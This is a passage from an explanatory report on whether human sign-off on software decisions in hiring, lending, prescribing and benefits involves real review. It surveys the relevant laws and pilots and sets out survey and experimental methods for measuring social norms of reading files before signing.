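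The change makes it possible to compare German and British lenders. A German lender may keep sign-off because the law forbids the alternative, but the law is a much weaker explanation for a British lender that still has officers approve every refusal. If British sign-off survives for several years, something else must be supporting it. Survival for a year or two would show little, because lenders may be waiting for the regulator's final guidance. The regulator opened a consultation on that guidance only on 31 March 2026.

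Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and benefit eligibility, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

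These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A recruiter who reviews rejections today is therefore not doing so because Article 14 requires it, although her employer may be preparing for it.

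### Hiring and firing

In hiring, the decision that affects the most applicants is rejection at the first screening, and a recruiter usually signs off on it. Suppose software ranks 400 applicants for one job. The recruiter reads the top 30 applications, picks 8 people to interview and rejects everyone else with one click. She has approved 392 rejections but read only 22 of those people's applications. If she were asked in a survey whether she reviews the software's recommendations, she could honestly say yes. A more informative question would be whether she ever opens an application that the software ranked below the cut.

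Article 22 of the GDPR gives European employers a reason to involve a person in rejecting applicants. American anti-discrimination law applies to rejections however an employer makes them, but no federal statute requires a person to make them. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will from 1 July 2027 require a person to confirm automated recommendations to discipline or fire workers. It does not require a person to confirm the rejection of job applicants. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

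For firing decisions, the Act comes closer than most such laws to requiring substantive review. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the human can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. It must also tell the worker in writing that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the Act. Once they show that the employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system.

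An employer could still meet many of these requirements with paperwork alone. The notice can be a form letter, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. The Act doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer might argue that its manager only consulted the score. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over the term. To find out whether the Act had changed behaviour, a researcher would have to ask managers which other evidence they opened before they agreed with the score.

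It is hard to say how often software already rejects or dismisses people on its own. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* cites an OECD survey in which 90 percent of American managers reported having at least one algorithmic management tool, against 79 percent in Europe and 40 percent in Japan. But the survey counted tools, which may monitor workers without ever firing anyone. In hiring, many application systems automatically reject people who give the wrong answer to a "knock-out" question, such as whether they have a work permit, and employers may not think of this as a decision.

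A recruiter probably cares about the opinions of the other recruiters on her team and the hiring manager who receives her shortlist. The manager will complain if the shortlist is late or weak, but he won't know whether it left out a good candidate. Rejected applicants know even less, and she will rarely hear from them again. She may therefore feel a lot of pressure to produce a shortlist quickly and very little to read the other applications. Firing is different because the dismissed worker's colleagues stay behind and talk about it. Unions may matter too, and the California Federation of Labor Unions backed SB 947. A manager could easily believe that others expect her to review a dismissal without believing that they expect her to review a rejected application.

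### Lending

A consumer lender's software commonly sorts applications into clear approvals, clear refusals and doubtful cases that go to an underwriter. The loan officer in the earlier examples signs every refusal, because that lender has kept sign-off on clear refusals too. At other lenders, an underwriter may sign only the doubtful cases. If she says that her colleagues always read the file, she may be right about the cases they see, even though most refusals go out without anyone reading them.

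The leading European case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A bank refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score for likelihood of repayment. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons). It then returned the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

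The court did not investigate how German loan officers work. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the bank makes no difference if staff nearly always follow the score. That may overstate the ruling slightly, since the court was classifying SCHUFA's score and did not say how much review at the bank would be enough. Still, if a bank's officers sign off on whatever result the score indicates, their signatures may not keep the score out of Article 22.

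American law entitles refused borrowers to reasons, but not to review by a person. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. But a letter written by software can meet the requirement by saying that her income was insufficient for the amount she requested, even if nobody at the lender considered her application. These notice rules therefore don't explain why an underwriter might read it.

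Figures on fully automated lending depend heavily on what is counted. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 55 percent of firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The survey counts a credit model that decides a million applications as one use, the same as a tool that sorts the post. Upstart, an American lending platform, reported in 2025 that about nine in ten loans made through it needed no human intervention by the company. That figure excludes refused applications, for which people usually want sign-off most.

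An underwriter's reference network probably includes her team, her supervisor, the credit committee and people she trained with who now work at other lenders. It may also include internal auditors, although she may care only about what they can prove. If most refusals at her bank go out without human review, she also knows how much her managers value that review. Learning this could lower both her empirical and her normative expectations.

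### Medicine

Physicians sign off on treatments for their own patients, and those who work for insurers sign off on refusals to pay for the care of other doctors' patients.

Software has had limited authority to diagnose in the United States since 2018, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a system that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the image. Prescribing has been slower to change. The best-known attempt to automate it is a pilot in Utah, which a company called Doctronic launched around the start of 2026. A patient with an existing prescription asks Doctronic's AI for a renewal, which costs $4 according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The AI either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug or renew a controlled one.

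State and federal law do not normally allow an AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Under the agreement described in the abstract of Stanford's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state will not enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms. The programme covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions.

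Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, the most famous American case of prescribing without sign-off, began with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a programme that worked without physicians, but that was planned for a later stage. Under the design that Dinsmore describes, a physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI prescribes alone and physicians check a random sample of about 10 percent. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase.

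In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, reviewing physicians departed from the AI in roughly 150 of every 1,000 requests, according to figures in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720 and escalated 280. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before renewing the other 9 percent (about 65 cases). They judged 31 percent of the escalations too cautious (about 87 cases).

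Utah has since gone further. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced on 5 October 2026. In one, Nolla Health uses AI to assess photographs of acne and choose a treatment, including for patients who have never had a prescription for it. At first, two physicians review every prescription before it goes to the pharmacist. In the second phase they review every case afterwards, and in the last they review a sample of at least 10 percent. To move to the next phase, the company must show that the AI and the physicians agreed in at least 95 percent of cases, and that the AI never failed to stop and call a physician when it should have.

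A physician who approves prescriptions without looking at them agrees with the AI every time, so careless review would help meet the 95 percent rule and end prior review. The rule against missed stops provides some protection, but only if somebody notices the missed stops. In the later phases, the record will still show an overseeing prescriber's identification number, alongside a note that AI initiated the prescription, even when no physician approved it in advance. A researcher who counted prescribers in the records would therefore overestimate how often physicians sign off.

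PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. An earlier law, SB 1120 of 2024, governs insurers. Since January 2025, it has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that the care isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still let software approve care.

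The people whose opinions matter to physicians are more organised than those who matter to recruiters. In April 2026 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the state asking it to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, worried about who would be liable for a bad refill. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, feared that prescriptions would lead to diagnostic tests. A Utah physician could reasonably conclude that prominent members of her profession disapprove of renewals without a doctor. But she may not care what they think, and may take more notice of the three colleagues who share her practice.

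The board and the state were partly arguing about different things. The board said that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making", which is a claim about what physicians should do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) in effect replied by describing what they do in practice. It says that in ordinary primary care a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review of recent test results. It adds that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. The office admits that precise national data on the depth of review are limited, and that AI renewals for chronic illness carry different risks from these other kinds of refill.

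A physician who read both documents would learn that many of her colleagues skim and that her licensing board thinks they shouldn't. Her normative expectations would rise and her empirical expectations would fall. If she reviews only when she believes enough others do, the office's memorandum might lead her to stop, even though the office wrote it to answer a question about access to medical records.

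Utah seems to have noticed that it matters whose opinion counts. Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the October expansion brought medical licensing officials, two large health systems and independent evaluators into the state's process. If physicians at those hospitals come to see AI renewals as normal, their colleagues elsewhere will have different people to look to.

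### Government benefits

In government, sign-off typically means a caseworker approving a decision to refuse, reduce or stop a benefit. The claimant usually can't apply elsewhere, which may be why legislatures, rather than individual offices, have often settled which decisions software can make alone.

In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Software could therefore grant an allowance that depends on a birth date, but not decide whether repaying a debt would cause undue hardship. Many benefits come under a parallel provision, section 31a of Book X of the social code, which allows full automation if nothing about the case gives an official a reason to deal with it personally, and doesn't expressly exclude discretionary decisions.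 Similar rules apply to tax assessments.

Much earlier, Britain's Social Security Act 1998 authorised an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make decisions on benefits. The Act therefore doesn't require a caseworker to read every file before stopping a payment, though departmental instructions and general principles of fair procedure might.

No single figure adequately captures how many benefit decisions take effect without a person, because one payment may combine an automatic calculation with a caseworker's finding of fact. From 2015 to 2019, under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, a method that turned out to be unlawful, and demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people. Officers had previously checked income discrepancies by hand. The scheme largely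 removed that check and left claimants to prove the calculation wrong, which made review more like an appeal.

A caseworker's reference network probably consists of her team, her manager and perhaps her union representative. Tribunal judges see only the cases that claimants appeal, but a caseworker whose decision a judge has criticised may think about that judge for years. Unlike rejected job applicants, claimants may speak to the same caseworker every month, and some caseworkers may come to care what claimants think of them. A researcher should therefore not assume that the network includes only people the caseworker works with.

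### When a signature involves no review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for, because they defer to bad recommendations and often make decisions worse when they overrule an algorithm. In his view, the policies still make faulty algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected and the blame falls on caseworkers. Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval.

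Some records of practice support him. In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the digital-rights group Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. At the American insurer Cigna, doctors signed off on refusals that a program had picked out by comparing diagnoses with a list of approved tests. ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the program was meant to speed up payment.

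The Utah figures are more encouraging, since physicians departed from the AI more than fifteen times as often as Polish clerks departed from their software, but the pilot's conditions favored disagreement. The physicians knew that the state was watching, and the company had to report disagreements. They could also disagree by asking for laboratory results, which is easier than overruling the AI. A physician clearing a queue of ordinary refills at the end of the day works under none of these conditions, so the Utah rate is probably closer to what reviewers are capable of than to their usual practice.

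A reviewer who rarely overrules the software may still be reading the files. Suppose the software is right in 99 percent of cases. A perfect reviewer would overrule only 10 recommendations in 1,000, so a manager could easily mistake him for one who never opened a file and overruled none. She could tell them apart by inserting 50 recommendations that she knows are wrong, and stopping them before they reach anyone. If the reviewer catches 45 of them, he is reading the files, but if he catches only 2, he is just signing off. The time each file stays open is a weaker test, because people can leave a file open without reading it, though a time of 1.2 seconds is hard to explain unless the reviewer isn't reading.

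### How a study can find a norm of signing and none of reviewing

Suppose a benefit office has 50 caseworkers (the numbers in this example are invented). When software recommends stopping a payment, a caseworker can approve it under her own name or leave it for an overnight batch that goes out under the office's name. The choice matters because if the system forced her to sign, we couldn't infer her preference from her signature. A researcher asks all 50 about signing and, separately, about reading the claimant's file before signing.

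| Number of caseworkers, out of 50, who | Signing | Reading the file |
|---|---|---|
| do it | 45 | 14 |
| believe that most colleagues do it | 46 | 9 |
| believe that most colleagues think one should | 44 | 12 |
| would do it if both beliefs were true | 46 | 15 |
| would do it even if both were false | 5 | 13 |

The last two rows can be used to estimate how many caseworkers' preferences depend on their expectations. If everyone who would sign regardless would also sign when both beliefs were true, 46 − 5 = 41 caseworkers prefer to sign because of their expectations. Most of them also have those expectations, so signing is a social norm in this office. For reading, the same subtraction leaves only 2 people. The 13 who would read anyway presumably do so from conviction, habit or fear of a tribunal, and the other 35 wouldn't read even if all their colleagues did and thought that they should.

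If researchers had asked only whether caseworkers "approve each recommendation before it takes effect", they would have captured the first column and might have reported a strong norm of human oversight. That norm would do little to protect a claimant whose payslip the software had misread, because his caseworker would very probably sign without reading the payslip.

Low readership would not by itself have ruled out a norm, since on Bicchieri's definition a norm can exist without anyone following it. If 44 of the caseworkers, instead of 15, had said that they would read the file if others did and thought one should, the office would have had a norm of reading that had lapsed because caseworkers no longer expected each other to follow it. Credible news that colleagues were reading again might then have revived it. With only 2 caseworkers whose reading depends on what others do and think, such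 news would have little effect. The office would do better to give caseworkers fewer cases, or to test whether they catch errors inserted on purpose.

The table below gives a starting description for each field. The reference networks are informed guesses, and a researcher would need to check them with the signers.

| Field | Behaviour to study | Signer | Legal duty, as of late 2026 | Likely reference network |
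|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and firing | Opening a low-ranked application before rejecting it; checking other evidence before a dismissal | Recruiter; line manager | EU: Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions. UK: software may usually decide, with safeguards. California: a human must corroborate firing and discipline that rely primarily on software, from July 2027 | Other recruiters and the hiring manager; for dismissals, the remaining staff and the union |
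| Lending | Reading the file before approving a recommended refusal | Loan officer or underwriter | EU: Article 22, which can cover the credit score itself after SCHUFA. UK: as for hiring. US: lenders must give specific reasons, but federal notice rules require no human decider | Team, supervisor, credit committee, former colleagues at other lenders |
| Medicine | Checking the patient's record before renewing a drug or refusing to pay for care | Treating physician; insurer's physician | Utah: approval before each renewal in a pilot's first phase, then review afterwards. California: a licensed professional must decide denials of care based on medical necessity | Colleagues in the practice, licensing board, professional associations |
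| Government | Reading the claimant's file before stopping a benefit | Caseworker | Germany: section 35a requires legal permission and excludes discretionary decisions, with separate rules for many benefits. UK: a computer may decide benefit claims | Team, manager, union, tribunal judges, perhaps regular claimants |

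## Measuring what signers expect of others

Once a researcher has chosen a behaviour and a reference network, she can ask signers what they believe about the people in that network. Many surveys skip this step. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, criticise a popular survey format that covers people's knowledge, attitudes and practices. A researcher using this format would ask recruiters what they know about their screening software, whether they approve of checking its recommendations and whether they do check them. She wouldn't ask what they think other recruiters do or approve of, so she couldn't distinguish a social norm from a shared personal conviction.

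### Four questions for a recruiter

Suppose a company's software recommends rejecting applicants, and a recruiter must approve each rejection before it goes out. The questionnaire first explains two terms. "Colleagues" are the other recruiters in the company who approve these rejections, and "opening" an application means looking at the applicant's own documents rather than the software's summary. It then asks:

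1. *Own conduct.* "Last week, did you open most of the applications that the software recommended rejecting before you approved the rejections?" (Yes / No)
2. *Personal normative belief.* "Do you think a recruiter in your job ought to open most of these applications before approving the rejections?" (Yes, because it is the right thing to do / Yes, but only to avoid trouble / No)
3. *Empirical expectation.* "Out of every 100 of your colleagues, how many do you think opened most of these applications last week before approving the rejections?"
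4. *Normative expectation.* "Out of every 100 of your colleagues, how many do you think would answer question 2 with 'Yes, because it is the right thing to do'?"

Question 3 repeats the wording of question 1, and question 4 refers back to question 2, so the researcher can compare recruiters' guesses with their colleagues' answers. Bicchieri and colleagues warn that mismatched questions prevent this comparison. If question 4 asked how many colleagues "value thoroughness", a recruiter could correctly guess 90 even if only 30 colleagues think anyone ought to open the applications.

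The answers to question 2 separate duty from prudence, because only duty counts towards a normative expectation. *Enabling Factors for Sustaining Open Defecation-Free Communities in Rural Indonesia* used similar wording to ask villagers how many people in ten thought one should use a latrine "because it is the right thing to do".

Asking for a number is also better than asking whether people agree with a statement. *Nurses' Attitudes and Clinical Judgment on Skin Disinfection Before Subcutaneous Injection* asked nurses how far they agreed that "most nurses around you" disinfect the skin, and that most think they should. A nurse who strongly agrees could have 55 percent in mind or 95 percent, and "around you" could mean her ward or the whole hospital. The study also treats personal belief, both kinds of expectation and fear of a reprimand as items on a single scale. A combined score would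 be little use for diagnosing sign-off, because a recruiter who reads because she thinks she should could get the same score as one who reads because her colleagues do.

Bicchieri and colleagues would add a question about prudential reasons, such as what a recruiter would gain or lose by approving the rejections unread. Her answer might show that she fears lawsuits, or that her weekly target leaves no time for reading.

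### Paying for correct guesses

A busy recruiter has little reason to think hard about what 100 colleagues do, so she may write down a round number or assume that they are like her. Researchers therefore sometimes pay for accuracy. They first ask a group of recruiters questions 1 and 2, without paying for any particular answer. They then ask recruiters to guess how the group answered, and pay them, say, £2 for each guess within five points of the true figure.

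Bicchieri and Chavez used this method in experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Proposers could offer an equal split, keep $8, or let a coin decide between the two. Responders marked the options they considered fair, and proposers guessed how many responders had marked each one, earning $1 for every correct guess. On average, proposers guessed that 79 percent of responders considered the coin flip fair, but only 52 percent did. They guessed that 10 percent considered the $8 split fair, but 22 percent did.

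Payment motivates people to try but doesn't make them better informed. This isn't a problem here because a recruiter acts on what she believes about her colleagues, and the researcher wants to record that belief even if it is wrong.

More seriously, the payment rewards her for predicting what her colleagues say they do rather than what they do. If she thinks that 30 in 100 open the applications but 60 will claim to, she should guess 60 to earn the payment. If the software logs each opened application, the researcher can avoid this problem by paying for accurate guesses about the log. This won't work for question 4, because no log records what people think.

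A single number also hides how sure the recruiter is. Two recruiters might both guess 70, one because she has sat beside her colleagues for years and the other because it sounded plausible. Wang (2022), in *Normative Expectations and Subjective Beliefs*, criticises Bicchieri's experiments for ignoring people's confidence and for offering weak incentives. Wang proposes a quadratic scoring rule, which pays people according to how much probability they gave to what turns out to be true. In a simple version, a recruiter reports the probability *r* that most of her colleagues open the applications, and receives

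*£10 × (1 − (1 − r)²)* if they do, and *£10 × (1 − r²)* if they don't.

Suppose she thinks the probability is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she earns 0.7 × £9.10 + 0.3 × £5.10 = £7.90 on average. If she claims to be certain, she earns only 0.7 × £10 = £7.00 on average. Whatever she believes, she earns the most on average by reporting it honestly. But the rule is hard to explain to a busy recruiter, and someone who dislikes risk may still report a probability closer to 0.5 than she believes.

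### Paying people to match one another

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber introduced the method used in the experiments on legal limits described earlier. It needs only one group of respondents. Each respondent rates an action on the same four-point scale of appropriateness and earns a bonus if her rating is the most common one, so she has to predict how most others will rate it. Charness, Dimant and colleagues find in *Experimental Methods* that methods of this kind are the most widely adopted and tested way of measuring norms.

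Suppose 200 recruiters rate this action: "A recruiter approves 50 recommended rejections without opening any of the applications." Of these, 100 choose very inappropriate (−1), 60 somewhat inappropriate (−⅓), 30 somewhat appropriate (+⅓) and 10 very appropriate (+1). The average rating is (−100 − 20 + 10 + 10) / 200 = −0.5, and the 100 who chose "very inappropriate" qualify for the bonus.

This rating measures a shared belief about what the group finds acceptable, but it can't show whether that belief is correct. Suppose that nearly all the recruiters privately consider review pointless, but each believes that the others consider it a duty. They would all rate skipping it as very inappropriate and win the bonus. The researcher would rightly conclude that they share a normative expectation, but to learn that it was false, she would also have to ask for their private opinions, as the two-step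 method does.

The method also leaves out empirical expectations unless researchers adapt it. *MECHANISMS Study*, a plan for research on teenage smoking, has pupils try to match their year group's ratings of how appropriate a behaviour is and also its estimates of how common the behaviour is.

Krupka and Weber originally asked people whether they themselves believed an action was appropriate, but paid them a bonus for giving the most common answer. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, tested whether this mismatch matters, using 1,228 online participants in the United States. Participants rated how appropriate it would be for someone with $10 to give a stranger each amount from $0 to $10. Some saw a reminder of the bonus with every question, and others never saw one after the instructions. A further group read new wording that asked directly what most people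 would say. Two more groups received no bonus; one gave their own views, and the other guessed most people's views.

The average ratings hardly differed between these versions, although many participants had misunderstood the task. In the first of two experiments, only 52 percent could recall whether they had to give their own view or most people's, and only 44 percent could recall what their pay depended on. When participants had to answer these questions correctly before starting, both figures rose to 69 percent, but the ratings still barely changed.

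Whether researchers can do without paying participants may depend on whom they study. König-Kersting points out that people's own views about sharing $10 were close to what they thought others believed, so a participant who answered the wrong question would still give much the same answer. Recruiters may be different. A recruiter who privately thinks review is a waste of time, but believes colleagues are committed to it, will report the opposite of what the researcher wants to know if they misread the question. It is safer to ask directly what most colleagues would say, which was also the best understood of König-Kersting's paid versions, and to check that participants understand the question before they begin.

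Payment can even make the results worse when there is no clear norm. *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (Fallucchi, 2020) tested whether people who want to match each other's answers will use another obvious reference point. The method held up when people had clear expectations about what was appropriate, but was more vulnerable to this when they didn't. Recruiters who have no idea what their colleagues think about unread rejections could all fall back on the staff handbook. Their answers would agree closely, and the researcher could mistake a company policy for a norm.

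### An invented survey of 200 recruiters

All the figures in this example are invented. A company's 200 recruiters answer the four questions, and the researcher pays for accurate guesses.

| | Recruiters' own answers | Average guess about colleagues | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened most of the applications | 90 of 200 (45%) | 70% | +25 points |
| Think one ought to, because it is right | 130 of 200 (65%) | 80% | +15 points |

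Recruiters overestimate both their colleagues' diligence and sense of duty. Only 90 recruiters opened the applications, so at least 40 of the 130 who think recruiters should open them did not.

The survey doesn't show what the 90 readers would do if their expectations changed, so a manager can't conclude from the guesses of 70 and 80 percent that a social norm keeps recruiters reading. Perhaps 80 of the readers would stop if they learned that most of their colleagues didn't read, in which case most of them have a conditional preference. But the table would be the same if 80 would continue, out of conviction or because they fear an audit, and then most of them would not have a conditional preference.

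The 90 recruiters who read the applications guessed on average that 81 percent of their colleagues open them, while the 110 who don't read them guessed 61 percent. Recruiters seem to read when they think others do. But suppose the company has two offices of 100 recruiters each, and one is much busier.

| | Quiet office | Busy office |
|---|---|---|
| Opened most of the applications | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
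| Readers' average guess | 90% | 50% |
| Non-readers' average guess | 90% | 50% |

Within each office, readers and non-readers expect the same of their colleagues. The readers' average is higher only because 70 of the 90 work in the quiet office: (70 × 90 + 20 × 50) / 90 = 81. Workload could explain the whole pattern, since people in the quiet office have time to read and can see others reading. Expectations could also matter a great deal, with 50 percent being too low to keep most people in the busy office reading. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

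The researcher could vary recruiters' expectations at random and see whether their choices change. This is a better test than asking them what they would do if their colleagues stopped reading, as in the earlier example of the benefit office. Bicchieri and colleagues doubt that people answer such questions well. They imagine asking a father what he would do if everyone around him turned against child marriage, and expect him to reply that this will never happen. A recruiter might say the same about her colleagues, or might like to think of herself as more independent than she is.

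### Misleading answers and how to check them

People tend to assume that others are like them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A recruiter who skips the applications may guess that most of her colleagues skip them too. In that case her conduct has shaped her expectation, not the reverse. To check for this, the researcher can compare the guesses of readers and non-readers who work with the same people. If the readers in one office guess that 81 percent of their colleagues read the applications and the non-readers guess 61 percent, they can't both be right, and the false consensus effect is a likely reason. In the invented company, the two groups' guesses agree within each office, so there is no sign of the effect. The researcher could also put questions 3 and 4 first for half of the recruiters, so that they guess about others before describing themselves.

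A recruiter may also give the respectable answer, especially if her employer runs the survey. Questions about other people are less embarrassing, but Bicchieri and colleagues suspect that members of a close group will protect its reputation too. They suggest randomised response for getting honest answers about personal normative beliefs, and a researcher could also use it for question 1. Each recruiter secretly tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she must answer "no, I didn't open most of them", and if it lands heads, she answers truthfully. Nobody can hold a "no" against her, because the coin may have required it.

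Suppose that 200 recruiters do this and 30 answer "yes". Only about half of them were free to say yes, so the estimated number of readers is 2 × 30 = 60, or 30 percent, compared with 45 percent when the researcher asked directly. The difference suggests that some recruiters had exaggerated. The coin also adds chance to the result, which makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

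Asking about the wrong network can produce accurate answers about people whose views don't influence the respondent. In *Diagnosing Norms*, Bicchieri mentions a Pakistani man who had lived in Milan for twenty years when he killed his daughter for "dishonouring" the family. He cared about the honour code of relatives and friends in his village in Pakistan, so questions about his Italian co-workers would not have explained the killing. A recruiter's network is easier to find. The researcher can ask the recruiter whose good opinion of her work she would mind losing, then repeat questions 3 and 4 for each group she names, such as her office, the hiring managers or recruiters at other firms. In the invented survey, respondents in both offices made guesses about the same 200 people but gave very different answers, which suggests that they mainly had their own office in mind.

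Researchers using the matching method can also name the network whose ratings respondents try to match. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked people in the United States about tipping and punctuality, and had them match the ratings of someone from either the same university or the same country of birth. A recruiter could try to match other recruiters in one round and hiring managers in the next. If the recruiter expects much more lenient ratings from hiring managers, the researcher has identified two possible sources of pressure that a question about "people at work" would have combined.

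The easiest mistake to miss is confusing "others approve" with "others think I should". Colleagues may admire a recruiter who stays until nine to open every application, yet not think that anyone has to do so or reproach her for going home. Bicchieri and colleagues make this mistake in a sample question that asks how many men think it is "good" that girls marry before 18. A man could think early marriage is good without thinking that fathers have a duty to arrange it. In the matching method, respondents should rate the omission as well as the action. If recruiters rate opening the applications as very appropriate and leaving them unopened as somewhat appropriate, they think review is optional.

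"They expect me to open the applications" is also ambiguous. It can mean that colleagues predict she will open them or that they think she ought to. A manager may predict that a lazy recruiter will skim while believing that he should read. *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms* measured these two expectations separately in a game where one player decides whether to trust another. The trusted players earned money for guessing how likely the others thought they were to cooperate and how many felt entitled to their cooperation.

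Finally, a question about sanctions can combine two questions. The nurses rated whether colleagues would "notice and reprimand" them for skipping disinfection. Recruiters should answer separate questions about noticing and reprimanding, since colleagues may disapprove of unread rejections without being able to detect them.

### Two 2026 studies of expectations about AI

Researchers have begun to use these measures for decisions that involve AI. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) applied the Krupka-Weber method to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf*.

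Their first experiment used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides £10 with another who has no say. A representative sample of 1,153 people in the UK rated each possible gift from £0 to £10. About half read that a person had chosen the division, and the rest read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants in both groups could earn 50p by matching the most common rating in their own group.

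Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate, but they rated every gift from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when a model made it. The largest difference, at £4, was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer in the Ultimatum Game. They considered it more acceptable to reject a generous offer, of 6 or more out of 10, when a model made it on someone's behalf, with differences of 0.12 to 0.17. There was no clear difference for offers of 5 or less. There was also no clear difference when a model did the rejecting, so participants didn't seem to mind a machine turning down a person's offer.

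These results suggest that delegating a decision can change what people think others find acceptable, even if people still agree on the best outcome. If that carried over to hiring, recruiters might expect others to be less tolerant of a harsh rejection when software alone chose it. But the differences are small, and the experiments measured ratings, not behavior.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, measured expectations after people had played a game with a machine. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and one computer program, which the researchers described to some groups as human and to others as AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and shared it equally among the four players, so each token given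 returned 0.375 tokens to the giver and 1.5 to the group as a whole. After each round, players saw the group's total but not who had given what.

Mutzner and colleagues had expected people to cooperate less with an AI, but contributions barely differed. Groups with the AI label gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less per player, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. The researchers treated any difference smaller than 5 tokens as negligible, though they hadn't specified that limit before collecting the data. In the survey, participants' median guess at what others had contributed was 40.8 tokens, against an actual 41.0. Their median guess at what others considered the right contribution was 45.6 tokens, with little difference between the two labels.

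The accurate guesses are unsurprising, because players had just seen ten rounds of group totals. Recruiters never receive such a report on their colleagues' reading, so their expectations could be much less accurate. Players also stated their expectations after the game, so they may have been describing what had happened rather than what had guided them. The figure of 45.6 is also hard to interpret because Mutzner and colleagues describe it differently in three places: as what others thought one should contribute, as what participants felt others expected of them, and as what participants believed others should contribute, which is a personal normative belief.

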